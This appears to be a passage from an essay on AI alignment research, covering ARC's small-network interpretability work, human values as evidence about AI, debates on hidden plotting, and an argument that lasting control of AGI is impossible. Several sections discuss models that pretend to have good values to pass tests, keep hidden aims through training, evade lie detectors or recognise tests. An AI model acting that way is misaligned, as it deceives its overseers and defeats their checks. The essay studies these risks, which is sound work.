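The best argument against relying on pragmatic methods alone comes from another comment under Gao's post. Suppose developers have a lie detector that reads a model's internal activity, and they keep adjusting the model until the detector stops going off. They may end up with an honest model or with one whose lies the detector misses. The commenter thinks most pragmatic methods are limited in this way, and that full understanding would be less limited because developers could find and correct the cause of the lying.

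This is a good reason for some people to keep working on the ambitious goal, as long as they can reach it in time. The commenter counts a line of research as promising if it could produce results given ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. Ten years is longer than the time left before the first general AI system in the Metaculus forecasts of 2026.

### The network with 432 parameters

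In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which is unrelated to the ARC Prize Foundation, offered the ambitious researchers a test. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. ARC says that it more or less fully understands one with 32 parameters, but it has failed to understand one with 432 despite substantial effort.

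Under ARC's unusually exact standard, an explanation must yield an estimate of the network's accuracy by reasoning from its parameters, without running it on examples. ARC then adds up the remaining surprise in bits, where one bit is the surprise of a fair coin landing heads. It counts the understanding as full if this total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network, because training can then account for whatever the explanation leaves to coincidence.

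The smallest network that ARC describes in detail has 10 parameters. It reads two numbers, a and then b, and has to say which position holds the second-largest, which with two numbers is simply the smaller. From its analysis, ARC was able to write a perfect version by hand, which works as follows:

1. It reads a and stores two values, max(a, 0) and max(−a, 0).
2. It reads b and replaces them with max(b − a, 0) and max(a − b, 0).
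3. It gives the first position a score of b − a and the second position a score of a − b, and chooses the higher score.

If the numbers are 3 and 5, it stores 3 and 0, then 2 and 0. The scores are 2 and −2, so it correctly chooses the first position. The trained network does almost the same thing, but some of its parameters are slightly off, and it makes a mistake about once in 13,000 tries. ARC worked out this error rate from the parameters. ARC's explanation left about 40 bits of surprise: 14 for the signs and sizes of the parameters, 4 for some comparisons between them, and 22 for two near-equalities that training must have found. ARC thinks this plausibly matches the amount of optimisation.

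The analysis essentially checks every case. The number of cases grows exponentially with the number of steps, so this approach won't work for larger networks. ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the work for the 32-parameter network, which handles three numbers.

The network with 432 parameters correctly identifies the second-largest of ten numbers 95.3% of the time. ARC knows roughly what five of its 16 neurons do. Several of them track the largest number so far with one number left out. This helps because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest. ARC used the idea to write a 22-neuron network that is right 99% of the time. But it couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to its own design, and most of the other 11 neurons in the trained network have too many connections to treat separately.

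ARC has asked other researchers for a method that estimates this network's accuracy from its parameters, at least as precisely as testing it on random examples would with the same amount of computation. ARC would consider such a method a major breakthrough, although finding one is probably easier than fully understanding the network. The language model GPT-3 has about 400 million times as many parameters as this network.

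The ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge, a 2026 prize competition, sets a similar problem. According to jamesrahenry's blog post *predicting a network without running*, contestants have to estimate the average outputs of a 32-layer network from its parameters, with too little computation to run it enough times for an accurate estimate. The parameters are random, so the network hasn't learned anything. A winning method could show that mathematics can replace many runs of a network, but not that people can understand what a trained network has learned. ARC says its wider approach is ambitious and mechanistic but perhaps not interpretability.

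In a narrow sense, the 10-parameter network is an existence proof, since somebody has understood a trained network completely. But like Presburger's arithmetic without multiplication, it may leave out whatever makes the full problem hard. A full explanation of the 432-parameter network would be a more informative first example, because it couldn't rely on checking every case.

For language models, the first example might be what Gao calls an interpretable GPT-1, a model with roughly the abilities of OpenAI's first language model, from 2018. The explanation would have to cover the whole model on all kinds of text, pass the strict metrics on which everything now scores zero, and let people predict how the model will respond to unfamiliar sentences. We would still learn little about alien concepts, since GPT-1 contained hardly any knowledge that people lack. Testing that part of the Principle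 of Explanatory Optimism requires a full explanation of a network that does something better than any person, such as AlphaZero.

### Human beings as a reason for hope

Supporters of the second goal have a candidate for a natural example. In 2022 the alignment researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope argued that their field had neglected humans, the only general intelligences available for study. Most people come to love their families, although their genes can't contain a description of any particular relative. So people must have some way of learning values from experience, starting from fairly crude rewards such as food, comfort and company. The values they learn concern real things. Few people would accept a device that gave them constant pleasure if it killed someone they loved.

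Turner and Pope want researchers to find out how this works. Nobody knows yet, but researchers can look for the mechanism knowing that it exists. Someone who understood it well enough could decide what an AI should value and train the AI to value it.

A common reply is that people are kind because evolution favoured kindness, and that AI will have a different history. This explains why people have the mechanism that makes them kind, but not how it works. Supporters of the argument answer that engineers could build aeroplanes without repeating the evolution of birds.

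A more serious objection is about power. People live among others of roughly equal strength and often benefit from cooperating with them. They treat animals, which are much weaker, far worse. A superhuman AI would be much stronger than people, so it might treat us more as we treat animals. Supporters reply that parents are much stronger than small children and usually love them, and that some people care a great deal about animals. These are real examples of concern for the weak, but a superhuman AI might have a greater power advantage over everyone than any parent has over a child. Even one of the argument's defenders agreed that a person who had held absolute power all their life would probably not be kind.

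Supporters also see hope in the differences between people. Picking the kindest of about 1,000 people takes only 10 bits of selection, since 2^10 is 1,024. They argue that if so little selection makes a noticeable difference, the mechanism probably has room for improvement beyond the human range. This is suggestive, but the tallest of 1,000 people is also noticeably taller than average, and continued selection alone could not produce people ten metres tall.

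### Human beings as a warning

In *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, Ruthenis (2023) uses the same example to reach the opposite conclusion. He calls humans an existence proof of systems that can powerfully steer the world towards their goals. People can also plot and deceive, and he thinks more intelligent people are better at it. People whose values differ only slightly are often bitter enemies, as the history of heresies shows. If we build systems like us but more powerful, with values even slightly different from ours, he expects those systems to defeat us.

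Both sides can cite human beings because an existence proof shows that whatever the instance does is possible, and people both learn to love their children and fight wars over small points of doctrine. To predict anything about AI from this, each side has to assume which human traits will carry over. Turner and Pope assume that researchers can find the mechanism behind people's better values and make it work in a much more powerful system. Ruthenis assumes that the values of AGI will differ at least slightly from ours, and that the difference will lead to conflict as it has among people. The human example doesn't support either assumption very strongly.

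The two sides also use different standards of success. People reliably acquire human values partly by definition, since we would call whatever values they acquired "human". If the standard is what evolution selected for, people are a much worse example. Evolution favoured people who left descendants, partly by making sex enjoyable. People then invented contraception, which let them enjoy sex without having children. Alignment researchers fear something similar, that an AI system could become clever enough to pursue what it was rewarded for in ways its makers never intended. Turner and Pope could answer that they want to copy how a child learns values, not how evolution shaped the species. That is reasonable, but they then need to show that an AI's values would stay stable as the AI gained new options.

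People's good behaviour also depends on more than their values. A shopkeeper may be honest because she values honesty, but also because cheating could lose her regular customers to competitors or get her prosecuted. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues note in *AI alignment is a human problem* that social norms and institutions don't yet constrain AI systems. To the extent that such pressures explain why people treat one another well, humans are weaker evidence that a powerful AI would behave well because of its values alone.

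### What current models can show

Ruthenis accepted that the language models of 2023 showed little sign of hidden plotting, and he thought they would be safe however large they became. But he took this as evidence that they were not the kind of system he worried about. In his view, the ability to plan freely makes a system both highly capable and dangerous, so the models were safe for the same reason that their abilities were limited. He feared that developers would conclude that AI is safe, then change the design to make it more capable without noticing that the change had removed the reason for their confidence.

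Ruthenis's warning about design changes is sound, but his claim about the models' limits looks weaker now. He predicted that they would not make great scientific discoveries on their own, but their descendants have solved research-level mathematics problems. He could reply that developers have since changed the training, as he expected them to. If they have, current models are closer to the systems he had in mind, and evidence about them is more relevant than it was in 2023.

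A critic replying to Ruthenis also argued that AI no cleverer than people but 100 times as fast could do more alignment research in a year than people have ever done, so the first useful systems may not need to be superhuman in any other way. The critic added that a model might be able to make complicated plans only by writing them out in words that people can read. The critic gave this about a 15% chance of still being true when AI can automate research, and another reader thought the chance was much higher. Being able to read the plans would help only if the written reasoning actually determines the model's behaviour.

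The critic also thought the title of Ruthenis's post was overstated, and Ruthenis partly agreed. The critic suggested careful experiments in which researchers deliberately give a model a particular fault. For example, they could train a model to have a hidden aim and see which methods reveal or remove it. If even one model kept its hidden aim through further training, that would refute the general claim that training removes such aims.

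Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Suppose we think a model is equally likely to have good values or to be pretending, and a model with good values always passes a certain test. If a weak pretender would pass only 20% of the time, a pass raises the chance of good values from 50% to 83%. If a more capable pretender would pass 95% of the time, a pass raises it only to 51%. Passing the same test is weaker evidence of good values as models become more capable. Interpretability could help, because a method that caught half of the capable pretenders by examining their internals would raise the figure to about 68%.

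### An argument that lasting control is impossible

Some people think the goal of lasting safety can't be reached at all. Roman Yampolskiy wrote in 2021 that nobody had published a proof, or even a rigorous argument, that people could control AGI in principle. But the lack of a proof that something is possible doesn't make it impossible. *Forrest Landry on Jim Rutt show*, an online discussion, contains a more definite argument based on the work of Forrest Landry. Its main steps are these:

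1. To keep an AGI safe, some process has to detect and correct changes in it that would eventually harm people.
2. Every part of the AGI affects its surroundings in countless small ways, and it takes many parts to monitor one. The AGI therefore can't keep track of all its own effects.
3. Detecting and correcting a problem takes time, during which a small effect may grow into a large one.
4. Changes that happen to help the AGI persist will tend to accumulate. Machines can survive a much wider range of temperatures and pressures than people can, so conditions that suit the AGI may be deadly to us.
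5. In the long run, the AGI will therefore make the world uninhabitable for people.

The argument's defender compares safe AGI to a perpetual-motion machine. A commenter objects that an AGI with good values would foresee the danger and prevent it, for instance by designing a successor with excellent error correction. The defender replies that this assumes what is in dispute and that error correction has limits.

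The defender is right about the first point, but the argument sets a higher standard for error correction than safety requires. Suppose a computer stores three copies of each bit and uses the majority value. If each copy independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong only about 3 times in a million. With five copies, it is wrong about once in 100 million. The computer doesn't have to trace what caused each error. In 1956 the mathematician John von Neumann showed that the parts that do the checking can themselves be unreliable, as long as they fail rarely enough. An AGI could therefore keep errors in its code extremely rare without tracking all its effects.

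However, copies protect only what is already in the code. If the code contains a mistaken idea of what people value, error correction will preserve the mistake. The defender similarly argues that errors become harder to define at higher levels, where one must judge what a circuit is for and not just whether a bit has flipped. This is a real difficulty, but the argument doesn't show that it is insurmountable.

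The step from imperfect control to eventual disaster is also doubtful. If the risk of disaster stays at 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is less than 1 in 20,000. But if the risk starts at 0.1% a year and halves every century, the chance of surviving forever is about 82%, even though control never becomes perfect. Landry's argument needs a reason why the risk couldn't keep falling, and the claim that some effects will always escape detection doesn't provide one.

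The argument may also apply to more than AGI. People can't track all the effects of their own technology, and some of those effects also persist and spread without anyone having chosen them. If that made disaster certain, human civilisation would be doomed with or without AGI. Someone may believe this, but then the argument is not an objection to AGI specifically.

The discussion also mentions Rice's theorem, which people sometimes use to argue that nobody can verify an AI. According to the theorem, no method can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. But developers need only one program that they can show to be safe, and they may design it with that in mind. Van Rooij and colleagues' theorem about learning had a similar gap.

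A convincing proof of impossibility would need a precise definition of safe AGI and a principle that covers every possible design, as conservation of energy covers every design for a perpetual motion machine. Landry's argument has neither in the form given there, so the comparison is premature. The defender more reasonably suggests that funders who have spent tens of millions of dollars looking for a way to control AGI could spend a few million finding out whether one exists. Even a failed attempt at a proof might show which assumptions a safe design has to avoid.

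### What would count as an aligned system

A first existence proof of alignment would be an AI system that surpasses people in most kinds of thinking and could act against human values without anyone stopping it, but doesn't. Good behaviour under close supervision wouldn't be enough, because a system waiting for an opportunity to act against those values would behave the same way. The system would also have to keep its values while it learned, gained new abilities and helped to design its successors.

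This is unusually dangerous to test. The Wrights could repair a crashed glider and try again, but people might not get a second chance after giving real power to a system with the wrong values. Researchers can run a safer test on a weaker system. They could choose a value, train a model to hold it, and then make the model much more capable. Next, they could give it what seems to be a real chance to gain by abandoning that value, in a setting where it can do no harm.

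If the model kept the value, and researchers could explain why from its internal workings, they would have an example of values surviving a large increase in ability. They would still have to show that the same explanation holds for a system more capable than they are, and that such a system hadn't simply recognised the test.
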